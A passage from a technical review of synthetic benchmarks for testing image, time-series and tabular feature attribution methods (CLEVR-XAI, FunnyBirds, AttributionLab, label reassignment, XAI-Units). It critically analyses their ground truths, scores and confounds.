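where A⁺(p) is the positive attribution to pixel p and x_i is the set of pixels in the cell. A uniform heatmap gets 1/n², which is 0.25 for a two-by-two grid and 0.11 for three-by-three. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports generally poorer scores on the larger grids. Some of that drop is to be expected from the lower chance level alone.

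Testers fill the grid with photographs that the network classifies confidently, to keep evidence for one class out of the other cells, but this doesn't always work. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* shows a grid with dogs of two breeds. The network classified each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid, the second dog affected the score for the first dog's breed. A heatmap that highlights both dogs loses points, although it may describe the network accurately. The network was trained only on single photographs and never had to learn to keep one dog's features out of another's score. In contrast, the network in CLEVR-XAI gets its answers wrong if it mixes up the objects.

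## Controlled variation: changing one factor and keeping the rest fixed

A heatmap may score badly on a grid of two dog breeds because the attribution method is poor, the network confuses the breeds or the pair of photographs was an unlucky choice. To separate these causes, a tester has to change one and keep the others fixed. Experimenters usually call this control, but Arras and colleagues use "controlled" in a different sense when they describe their testbed.

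### Three meanings of control

Control can mean removing unintended cues, as CLEVR-XAI does with its uniform grey floor.

It can also mean knowing the process that generated the data, which is how CLEVR-XAI gets its answers and masks.

Finally, it can mean varying one factor at a time, for example making a ball larger while keeping its colour, position and the rest of the scene the same. Only this kind of control shows what causes a change in the network's output or in a heatmap's score. CLEVR-XAI lacks it because the generator makes every scene at random, so the dataset has no pairs of scenes that differ in only one respect. Anyone with the generator can create such pairs by editing one entry in a scene graph and rendering the scene again.

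### CLEVR-XAI scores by confidence and size

Without such pairs, a tester can still sort the existing cases. For the simple questions, Arras and colleagues selected the answers to which the network gave a probability above 0.99999 and, separately, the questions whose target covers at least 1,000 of the image's 16,384 pixels. The table gives the mean mass accuracy with the narrow mask.

| Method | All correct answers | Very confident answers | Large targets |
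|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Gradient trails LRP by 36 points across all questions but by only 9 on large targets. Against Integrated Gradients, it goes from 22 points behind across all questions to 2 points ahead on large targets. The method and the network are the same in both cases, so the score reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the quality of the method. Adding more small objects to the scenes will therefore widen the gap between LRP and Gradient. Gradient gains only 2 points when the network is very confident, so uncertain answers explain little of its low overall score.

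A larger mask also captures more relevance by chance. A uniform heatmap averages 0.026 over all the simple questions. On the large targets it would score at least 0.06 and at most 0.12, the upper limit being set by the maximum target size of 2,040 pixels. This could explain all of Grad-CAM's improvement, which is roughly in proportion to mask size, but not Gradient's improvement of 33 points.

Size may not be the cause either. The filter removes all the small objects, which cover at most 548 pixels, and most of the large ones, which average 679 pixels. The objects that remain are large, close to the camera and mostly unobstructed. Arras and colleagues wanted to exclude hidden objects because questions about them are harder. But size, distance and obstruction all change together, so the table can't show which of them helps Gradient. One could find out by rendering each scene twice, changing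 only the target's size, and asking a question that doesn't mention size.

### FunnyBirds: removing one part of a bird

*FunnyBirds* (2023), by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, introduces a dataset designed for changing one factor at a time. The images show rendered cartoon birds, and the network has to name the species. The generator builds each bird by attaching parts to the same neutral body, choosing from 4 beaks, 6 pairs of wings, 4 pairs of feet, 3 pairs of eyes and 9 tails, which makes 2,592 possible birds. Hesse and colleagues picked 50 of these at random as the species and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints. A human expert classified 97.4 percent of the test images correctly. The team left out photographic backgrounds and textured parts because these hardly changed the results.

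The generator removes a bird's tail by rendering the same scene without it, which reveals whatever was behind the tail. To keep such images in distribution, Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five random parts from each image in half of the training set. A bird without its tail may fit several classes, so they treated every class that has all the remaining parts as correct, with equal probability.

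The same network handles both the intact and the altered images, unlike in remove-and-retrain. The drawback is that this network differs from an ordinary classifier. Because any part could be missing during training, it had to learn to use all five, whereas a network trained on complete birds might use only two or three.

As before, the importance g_j of a part is how much the network's class score drops without it.

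If the score is 10 for the whole bird, 6 without the beak and 9.5 without the tail, then the beak's importance is 4 and the tail's is 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues also checked for unintended cues. With all five parts removed, the network could not do better than guessing, so the background carries no information about the class. Yet one of the networks they tested, a B-cos network, which is meant to be easier to explain, still used the background. When they removed background objects one at a time, its class score fell by at least 5 percent for 13 percent of the objects. A faithful heatmap of this network would therefore show some relevance on the background.

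### How FunnyBirds scores an explanation

To compare a heatmap's pixel scores with the removal results, which have one number per part, Hesse and colleagues add up the relevance inside each part's outline. They count a part as highlighted if it has at least t percent of the total, and choose t automatically to balance highlighting too little against too much. They then run six tests, each scored from 0 to 1.

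- *Controlled synthetic data check.* Some sets of parts are enough to identify a species among the 50. If P is the set of highlighted parts and P₁, P₂, … are the sufficient sets, the score is the largest value of |P ∩ P_i| / |P_i|.
- *Preservation check.* The tester removes every part that is not highlighted. The score is the share of images for which the predicted class stays the same.
- *Deletion check.* The tester removes the highlighted parts. The score is the share of images for which the predicted class changes.
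- *Distractibility.* A part or background object counts as unimportant if its removal lowers the class score by less than 5 percent. The score is the share of unimportant items that the explanation does not highlight.
- *Single deletion.* The tester ranks the five parts by their relevance and by their importance g_j, and computes the rank correlation ρ. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, averaged over the images, so 0.5 means no correlation.
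- *Target sensitivity.* The tester picks two other species, each of which shares two parts with the bird, with no overlap between the pairs. The heatmap for one species should put more relevance on its own pair than the heatmap for the other species does. Random heatmaps score about 0.5. A program that only outlines objects scores 0, because its two heatmaps are identical.

Completeness is the average of two numbers, the distractibility score and the mean score on the first three tests in the list. Correctness is the single deletion score, and contrastivity is the target sensitivity score.

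### What the removals revealed

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, and the table shows a selection. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. RISE hides random regions many times and scores each pixel by the network's average output when that pixel is visible. BagNet and ProtoPNet are networks with built-in explanations. BagNet classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, while ProtoPNet compares patches with learned examples.

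| Method | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
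| RISE | VGG16 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| RISE | ResNet-50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| RISE | ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| BagNet | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Correctness is the weak point of every method. The highest score, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58, and the correlation for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 is only 0.18. The methods are fairly good at finding the parts that matter but poor at ranking them. ProtoPNet's correctness score of 0.24 means that it tends to rank more important parts below less important ones.

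A method's results also depend on the network. Grad-CAM has the best mean score of the general-purpose methods on VGG16, but its contrastivity on ViT-B/16 is no better than chance. Integrated Gradients performs best across the three networks. Taking absolute values of its scores lowers its contrastivity on all three, from 0.91 to 0.74 on ViT-B/16, perhaps because negative relevance marks the parts that are evidence against a species.

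Some of the low scores come from the conversion to parts. LIME averages about 0.3 because Hesse and colleagues use it only to mark regions as important or unimportant, although it also computes coefficients. This leaves no ranking to test, so they assign it zero for both correctness and contrastivity. On completeness, it scores between 0.86 and 0.91.

Small differences in score between explanation methods mean little. When Hesse and colleagues trained a second set of networks, the mean score changed by up to 0.039, and scores on single tests of the vision transformer changed by up to 0.13. Using 2,500 test images instead of 500 changed the mean by no more than 0.009. Grad-CAM's lead of 0.01 over Integrated Gradients on VGG16 is therefore too small to show that it is the better method.

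The dataset also allows experiments that vary two factors separately. Hesse and colleagues examined a method that explains why a bird is classified as one species rather than another by swapping image regions between two birds until the prediction changes. They counted the swaps that did not involve the same part in both birds, such as an eye for a neck. Pairs that differed in one part averaged 1.65 such swaps when the viewpoints matched and 1.30 when they did not. Pairs that differed in about four parts averaged 2.75 and 2.62, respectively. The number of differing parts mattered more than the viewpoint, which would be difficult to establish from photographs. However, the count measures how plausible the swaps look to people, and an implausible swap may still correctly describe what changes the network's prediction.

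### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to three other kinds of data.

For binary images, they turned the birds into white silhouettes on black. This left 47 of the 50 classes, because some species differ only in colour. For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded each point's distance from a fixed centre, giving a sequence of up to 1,251 values. To remove a wing from the series, they removed it from the image and traced the outline again.

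Their tabular data has three features, each with a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/100. The label is 1 if

0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

A row has no part to remove, so the change in the network's output when one feature is lowered by a single step is taken as that feature's importance. The changed row is still on the grid, so it isn't out-of-distribution.

The networks differ in quality, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.98 for the tables, 0.89 for the silhouettes and only 0.63 for the time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues rightly argue that this does not invalidate the test. The importances come from the network's own outputs, so they apply even when its predictions are wrong, whereas CLEVR-XAI has to leave wrong predictions out.

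The similarity between an explanation e and the importances g is Σ_j min(e_j, g_j), with each set of scores scaled to sum to 1. It ranges from 0 for scores with no overlap to 1 for identical scores. Three methods in the table are new to this report. DeepLIFT traces the difference from a baseline input back through the layers, T-SHAP computes Shapley values for stretches of a time series, and LORE fits simple rules to the network's behaviour near the input.

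| Method | Binary images | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| T-SHAP (windows) | – | 0.42 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

Gradient's 0.98 on tabular data looks like a triumph, but it follows almost directly from the choice of intervention. With a step of h = 1/100,

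g_j = f(x) − f(x with x_j lowered by h) ≈ h · ∂f/∂x_j.

This is a finite-difference approximation of the gradient. The factor h is the same for all three features, so scaling the scores removes it. The test therefore compares the gradient with an estimate of the gradient.

A larger intervention can rank the inputs very differently from a small one. For the row x = (1, 0.5, 0.5), the weighted sum in the label's formula is 0.765. Lowering x₁ by one step changes the sum by 0.00006, because the sine curve is flat at that point. The same step changes it by 0.0028 for x₂ and 0.0014 for x₃, so x₁ has about 1 percent of the importance. Setting each input to zero in turn lowers the sum by 0.5 for x₁, 0.177 for x₂ and 0.088 for x₃, which gives x₁ 65 percent.

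Both rankings are correct, but one describes the effect of a small decrease and the other how much each value contributes compared with zero. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP all used zero as the reference value, so their scores of 0.56 to 0.64 mostly reflect a difference in what they measure and are weak evidence that they explain the network badly.

The silhouette scores are also hard to interpret. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give every pixel in a part the same importance, so a heatmap has to fill the part evenly to score well. Suppose only the wing matters and it covers 200 pixels. A heatmap that puts all its relevance on 50 pixels along the wing's edge has a similarity of 50 × 1/200 = 0.25, even though it highlights the right part. Hesse and colleagues add up the relevance within each part before comparing, so they would give this heatmap full credit.

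A second measure, which estimates how reliably important pixels outrank randomly chosen ones, reverses the order of the methods. LIME has the lowest similarity on silhouettes but scores highest on this measure, at 0.93, while Gradient scores 0.50, which is chance level. On a silhouette, LIME's patches follow the outline of the bird, so it easily finds the bird but not the part that matters.

These interventions may also change more than one thing. Removing a part from a silhouette sets its pixels to black, so removing an eye in front of the head leaves a hole where the original FunnyBirds images would show the head. In the time series, removing a wing usually changes the length of the outline, so later values shift even though the bird's other parts are unchanged. A part that lies entirely inside the outline does not appear in the series.

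RISE's lead on the time series is more informative than Gradient's lead on the tables, because RISE hides random stretches of a series, which is similar to removing a part but not the same. KernelSHAP's score of 0.01 may be due to its set-up. It treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used a small reference dataset to keep the computation feasible.

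### Adjusting a planted signal

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a software package that generates more typical time series than outlines of birds. Every series is a sum x = n + f, where n is a background, such as random noise, a trend or a seasonal wave, and f is a planted feature that is zero outside a time window. The user separately sets the type of background and the position, length and strength of the feature. The package records the window as the ground truth mask and computes mass accuracy and rank accuracy, among other scores.

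In Baer's example, each series has 100 time steps of random noise, and a feature three times as strong as the noise takes up 30 of them at a random position. The feature is a single pulse in one class and a short oscillation in the other. A tester could weaken the feature step by step and record the strength at which each attribution method stops identifying it.

Keeping everything else fixed is difficult in such an experiment. If the tester keeps the same network, weak features may be unlike anything in its training data. If the tester trains a new network for each strength, the network changes along with the data, and either change could cause a lower score. FunnyBirds avoids this problem by including the interventions in the training data. A tester could do the same here by training one network on features of many strengths.

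Baer assumes that a network with high accuracy probably relies on the planted feature if nothing else distinguishes the classes, and warns that the generator may accidentally introduce other differences. This can easily happen in the example, which includes a standard normalisation that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If each series is normalised separately, a pulse raises the mean, so the noise around it ends up slightly below zero. The oscillation completes three full cycles and leaves the mean unchanged. A network could then tell the classes apart by the background level, outside the mask. Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this, which is one reason some designers set a network's weights by hand.

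### Interactions that single changes miss

Removing one feature at a time works best if the features contribute independently. Suppose a network's output depends on two features, A and B, and both are present. The table compares three ways the network could combine them. The last column gives the Shapley value, which SHAP approximates.

| Rule | Output with both | Without A | Without B | Without both | Importance of each by removal | Shapley value of each |
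|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (half from each) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OR (either is enough) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND (both are needed) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the OR rule, removing either feature changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero, although the output depends on them entirely. Under AND, each gets full importance and the total is 2, twice the output. The Shapley value avoids both oddities but is the same in all three rows, so it can't show which rule the network follows. For that, the tester has to remove both features and compute

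I = f(A and B) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither),

which is 0 for the sum, −1 for OR and +1 for AND. An XOR rule, under which the output is 1 if exactly one of the features is present, is harder still, because the same feature raises the output in one case and lowers it in another. XAI-TRIS, an image testbed with planted shapes, includes a task of this kind.

OR rules are likely in FunnyBirds, since several different sets of parts can be enough to identify a species. The controlled synthetic data check allows for this by accepting any sufficient set, but the distractibility and deletion checks conflict, so no heatmap can do perfectly on both. Suppose either the beak or the tail is enough for a network to recognise a species. Removing just one barely lowers the network's score for that species, so both parts count as unimportant, and a heatmap that highlights them loses points for distractibility.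 But the prediction changes only if both are removed, so a heatmap has to highlight both to pass the deletion check.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes a simplified model in which each part acts separately. They defend it because most explanations give one score per feature, so testing them on combinations would not yet be sensible. That is a fair reason not to penalize a heatmap for leaving out interactions, but an importance of zero for a redundant part still shouldn't be treated as the truth.

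Interactions are probably not the only cause of the low correctness scores. BagNet adds up the evidence from small patches, so interactions between distant parts should be weak. Yet its correctness is only 0.76, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.5. Scoring by rank may also lower correctness. If two or three of a bird's five parts hardly matter, their order is close to random, but it counts as much as the order of the important parts.

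FunnyBirds could measure the interactions directly. Keeping or removing each of the five parts gives 2⁵ = 32 versions of each bird, and the network was trained on birds with any number of parts missing. Rendering every version of the 500 test images would produce 16,000 images, fewer than the training set contains, and would give exact Shapley values and the interaction I for every pair of parts. But the number of versions doubles with each additional part, so an object with 20 parts would require more than a million versions per image.

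## Making sure the model uses the planted features

FunnyBirds tests which parts a network uses by removing them. Many other testbeds skip this step. Their designers plant a feature that predicts the label, train a network, confirm that it is accurate and then treat the planted feature as the correct explanation. This assumes that an accurate network must have learned to use the whole feature.

### An accurate network can ignore what the designers planted

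*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that high accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the planted features. A network that separates pictures of squares from pictures of circles without error may use the whole square, only its straight sides or only its corners. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases like this, where many models are equally accurate on the same data but use different information. A mask that covers the whole square correctly marks where the square is, but it may include parts the network doesn't use.

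Zhang and colleagues showed that this can happen by training a network on just two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other has a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Either object is enough to tell the classes apart, so a designer would include both in the mask. The network classified both images correctly. They then split each image into two, one with the central object and one with the edge object. The network still classified both edge images correctly, but only one of the two central images, which is no better than guessing.

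They conclude that the network used only the edge objects and ignored the central ones. The evidence is thin because it consists of only four test images. All four were also out-of-distribution, since the network was never trained on single objects. The edge objects were the easier cue, because they differed in position as well as shape. The experiment shows that an accurate network can ignore a planted feature, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in a testbed with thousands of varied images.

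The usual scores are misleading when the network uses only the edge object but the mask includes both objects. A heatmap that puts all its relevance on the central object still gets a mass accuracy of 1.0. Rank accuracy is higher when a heatmap fills the mask, so one that correctly highlights only the edge object gets a lower score.

### Label reassignment

One remedy is to change the data so that a network can't be accurate without using the planted feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, illustrate the problem with X-ray images. If every image with cancer carries a watermark, a network could still recognise the tumours and ignore the watermark. So before planting anything, they weaken the connection between the original images and the labels.

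With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then plant the feature according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image whose new label is "cancer". Without the watermark, the most a classifier can get from an image is its original label. Answering with that label is right with probability r, and answering with the opposite is right with probability 1 − r. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most

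p* = max(r, 1 − r).

A classifier that ignores the watermark can be expected to get at most 80 percent right when r = 0.8, and at most 50 percent when r = 0.5, because the new labels are then coin flips. With more than two classes, the designer specifies the probability R_ij that label i becomes label j, and the limit is the largest of these probabilities.

On a finite test set, a classifier could exceed the limit by luck. The probability that one limited to p* gets at least k of N test images right is at most

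Σ_{n=k}^{N} C(N, n) · p*ⁿ · (1 − p*)^{N−n},

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n images out of N. For 190 correct answers out of 200 with r = 0.5, this comes to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so luck can be ruled out. With r = 0.9, the same result has a probability of about 0.008. In a batch of 100 networks that all ignored the watermark, roughly one would then reach 95 percent by chance. The guarantee is therefore only as strong as the gap between the accuracy reached and the limit.

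The mask also has to allow for networks that use a feature's absence. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could classify an image as negative because it has no watermark at the top, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight the empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues use the term "effective region" for the pixels that a manipulation changes. They mask every image with the joint effective region, which is the union of the effective regions for all classes. If only one class gets a watermark, the mask for the other images still covers the place where the watermark would have been.

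### Objections to BAM's ground truth

Zhou and colleagues developed this method partly because they doubted earlier testbeds, including BAM. They objected mainly to the series of scene networks trained with dogs in one to ten scene classes. The scenery alone identifies every scene, so such a network could be fully accurate without using the dog.

Accuracy fell in most of these networks when Yang and Kim removed the dog. Zhou and colleagues reply that the altered images were out-of-distribution, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the images were unfamiliar to the networks. They also point out that cutting out the dog leaves a dog-shaped hole. A heatmap that highlights the scenery around the hole may therefore correctly reflect a network's use of the outline to recognise the dog.

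The comparison between BAM's object network and its scene network is better supported. BAM pairs every object with every scene equally often, so a network that used only the scene would name the right object about 10 percent of the time. The object network reached 91.1 percent, so, as with label reassignment, it must have used the object or its outline.

A dataset that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2020 fares worse. It contains dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly predict the animal, and its mask covers only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on it and found that the network was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together, so there was no basis for excluding the animal from the mask.

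### Bird photographs with planted artefacts

For their own experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of several bird species that networks easily confuse, 1,200 per species, and set aside 100 of each for testing. They used five artefacts: blurring the outer part of the photograph, dimming the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and stamping "IMG" and four random digits somewhere in a rectangle.

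They trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species with one randomly chosen artefact. With r = 0.5 and the artefact in positive images only, the species carried no information about the label. They compared attribution methods only on the 70 networks with test accuracy above 95 percent. The score was the share of absolute attribution that fell inside the joint effective region, and it should be close to 100 percent.

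None of the five methods (Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP) consistently came close to a perfect score. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 percent of its attribution in regions that covered an average of 40 percent of the image. A uniform heatmap would score 40 percent, so SHAP's score is slightly less than halfway from there to a perfect one. The methods often detected a watermark's effect better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. LIME, for example, can hide a watermark to measure its effect but cannot add a missing one. A user could therefore be misled about why the network gave a negative answer.

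Some of the shortfall may arise because the network uses features other than the planted ones, not because the methods are wrong. A network can judge more reliably whether the centre of a photograph is dimmed if it compares the centre with its surroundings. The surroundings alone don't predict the label, but they help the network interpret the centre, which makes them suppressor variables. Label reassignment rules out a network that uses only features outside the joint effective region, but not one that uses them together with the artefact. Zhou and colleagues' claim that these features "absolutely cannot contribute" to high accuracy is therefore too strong. This explanation for the shortfall is much weaker for a watermark, which a network can read without the rest of the photograph.

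The scores can also be too high. The mask for the watermark covers the whole rectangle in which it could have been stamped, so relevance on an empty part of the rectangle counts as correct. High accuracy proves that the network uses something in the rectangle but doesn't show which part, so the Rashomon effect remains within the mask.

Two further experiments varied how much the network relied on the artefact and how visible the artefact was. A network must rely more on the artefact as it becomes more accurate during training, so the score should rise. It rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP's score also increased with the watermark's font size, while the other combinations of method and artefact showed no consistent trend with visibility. SHAP therefore worked better on conspicuous watermarks, which people are most likely to notice without it.

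### Correct only at r = 0.5

For larger values of r, the network can use the bird as well as the artefact, and it is no longer obvious how much attribution each should get. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values based on accuracy to determine the shares. For a nearly perfect network, they calculate that the artefact's share should be at least 1.5 − r, which is 0.7 at r = 0.8 and 0.5 at r = 1. Across 120 networks, all more than 95 percent accurate, SHAP's score on watermarks clearly decreased as r grew. Most other combinations of method and artefact did not follow the expected pattern.

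Failing to meet this standard should not count against the methods. Zhou and colleagues calculate how accurate the network would be with only the artefact available by comparing its answer for one image with the label of another that has the same artefact. At r = 1, all images with a watermark have the same label, so a network that recognises the birds perfectly and ignores the watermark still scores perfectly on this comparison. The calculation then assigns the watermark half the credit even though the network doesn't use it. They admit that this consequence is counterintuitive and leave open whether the definition is reasonable. The definition again substitutes a ground truth about the data for one about the network. The test avoids this problem at r = 0.5, where the network's use of the artefact can be established from its accuracy.

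Setting r = 0.5 makes the task less realistic. Half of the labels are wrong on average, the species no longer matters and the network becomes an artefact detector. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers first train a network that must use a known artefact and check that their attribution method finds it, before explaining the network they care about. If the method fails, they would have good reason to distrust it, but finding a large watermark wouldn't show that it can find a subtle cue in a network trained on the correct labels.

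### The same method applied to text

Label reassignment also works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Their network processed each review in both directions and combined its words using attention weights, which people often treat as importance scores. It was over 97 percent accurate, which was possible only if it used the articles. The articles received only 8.6 percent of the attention, close to their 7.9 percent share of the words.

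The attention weights may still correctly describe part of the computation. They apply to internal vectors that each contain information from neighbouring words, so the network can get information about an article from the vector of the word next to it. But the experiment shows that we can't interpret an attention weight as the importance of the word in that position.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which one part selects words and another predicts the label from those words alone. Most of these models selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label, the models also selected some articles from the other half, particularly when trained by reinforcement learning. A model can predict the label correctly as long as it selects one useful article, so it can be accurate without leaving out the useless ones.

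### Setting the weights by hand

In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues choose every weight in the network themselves instead of training it, which avoids uncertainty about what it has learned. In their main task, each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background. They reset about half the pixels in each patch to the background colour at random. The network has to name the colour with the most pixels.

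It starts with a colour detector built from rectifier units, written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For whole numbers, the unit

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

outputs 1 if x is greater than i and 0 if not. Subtracting one such unit from another gives a detector for a single number N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x)).

For N = 127, an input of 127 is greater than 126 but not greater than 127, so the output is 1. An input of 130 is greater than both, so the output is 0. A colour is a triple of red, green and blue values, and the detector for the colour (R, G, B) is

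C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2).

This is 1 only if all three values match. If only two match, the sum is 2 and the output is 0.

Convolutional layers then add up the detector's outputs to count the pixels of each colour. In the simplest version, all their weights are 1. In another, the weights vary, but each pixel still adds exactly 1 to the count. Finally, a softmax function turns the four counts into probabilities.

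The design has two properties that a trained network isn't guaranteed to have: sensitivity, where adding or removing any coloured pixel changes the output, and symmetry, where each such pixel changes it by the same amount. The network therefore can't use only the corners of a patch. For the winning colour, the ground truth is +1 for its own pixels, −1 for pixels of the other three colours and 0 for the background.

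Symmetry holds for the counts but not for the final probabilities. Suppose the four colours have 300, 280, 200 and 100 pixels. One more pixel of the second colour lowers the winner's probability by about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, and one more of the third lowers it by about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴, yet the ground truth is −1 for both. Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, were applied to the output after the softmax, so their scores for negative relevance are hard to interpret. Even designers who know every weight have to decide which output an explanation is about.

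### What AttributionLab found

Zhang and colleagues score each heatmap on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the heatmap's relevance that falls on the right pixels, and recall is high only if the heatmap fully covers those pixels. They combine the two into an F1 score and count 0.5 or more as a pass.

DeepSHAP passed when the sign of the relevance was ignored but failed on positive and negative relevance separately. It often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. The softmax problem can't explain this, because those pixels have identical effects. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, although the two colours look almost the same. Occlusion, which covers small patches and measures the change in output, depended just as much on the fill colour.

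LIME's result depended on how it divided the image into patches. It failed with one segmentation algorithm and passed with another. With a third, it would have passed if the threshold had been 0.6. Grad-CAM passed for positive relevance, but Zhang and colleagues had blurred the ground truth to allow for its coarse maps.

They also used the network to test evaluation methods. In one version, any colour other than the background and the expected colours activates extra channels with random connections to the counter, so unfamiliar colours have unpredictable effects. This imitates a trained network's response to out-of-distribution inputs. They then ranked eight attribution methods with each of three perturbation tests and calculated how closely each ranking correlated with the one based on the ground truth. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order.

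| Perturbation test | With unpredictable response | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (adds the highest-scoring pixels first) | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion (removes the highest-scoring pixels first) | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N (removes random sets of N pixels) | 0.65 | 0.81 |

All three tests agree less with the ground truth when the network responds unpredictably, which supports the earlier criticism of pixel perturbation. The exact values are doubtful, because the ranks listed in the paper's appendix for the unpredictable case give correlations of −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02, which would make the tests look even worse. With only eight methods, a correlation of 0.42 is also weak evidence of agreement.

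Since the weights are known, a method's failure in AttributionLab can't be blamed on a network that learned something unexpected. Zhang and colleagues use this to refute general claims. One network on which a method scores too low disproves the claim that it is faithful for every network of that kind. Passing proves much less, because the method could still fail on another network.

A failure matters more if the hand-built network closely resembles the networks people want to explain. It has layers of the usual types, but its colour detector switches on extremely abruptly. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from the background colour (20, 20, 20) to the orange (255, 127, 0), and the orange detector outputs zero for the first 99.7 percent of that path. A trained network would be unlikely to learn such a function, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fully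 resemble a trained one.

### Unit tests for attribution methods

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses hand-set networks for many small tests, each of one kind of behaviour, like programmers' unit tests. In the simplest test, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In the conflict test, one feature can cancel another. For example, a medical model usually treats a normal temperature as a good sign but disregards it if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Another test covers "pertinent negatives", features whose value of zero affects the output, such as a heart rate of zero.

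For comparison, they trained an ordinary network on each dataset. The table gives the mean squared difference between each method's scores and the ground truth, first for the hand-set network and then for the trained one. Lower values are better, but values in different columns are not comparable. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Pertinent negatives | OR |
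|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.034 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 11.899 / 0.953 | 3.287 / 0.066 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.352 / 0.180 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.010 / 0.034 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.000 / 0.247 | 0.064 / 0.063 |

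The methods perform similarly on the weighted sum but differ on the other tests. In the conflict test, the cancelling feature switches off the hidden unit that carries the other feature. The gradient through that unit is then zero, so gradient-based methods give both features a score of zero. Lee and colleagues think these methods did better on the trained networks because training spreads the conflict over several neurons.

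Zero may still be a reasonable answer, though. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the output and a second feature cancels it, so the output is 0. Lee and colleagues define the ground truth by setting the cancelling feature to zero first, then the other feature. The output rises from 0 to 2 and then returns to 0, so the cancelling feature gets −2 and the other gets +2. In the opposite order, the output stays at 0 and both features get 0, as they do in the gradient-based explanations. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives −1 and +1. Setting the weights by hand determines what the network computes but not how to divide the credit between features, so the scores in this column partly measure agreement with Lee and colleagues' choice of order.

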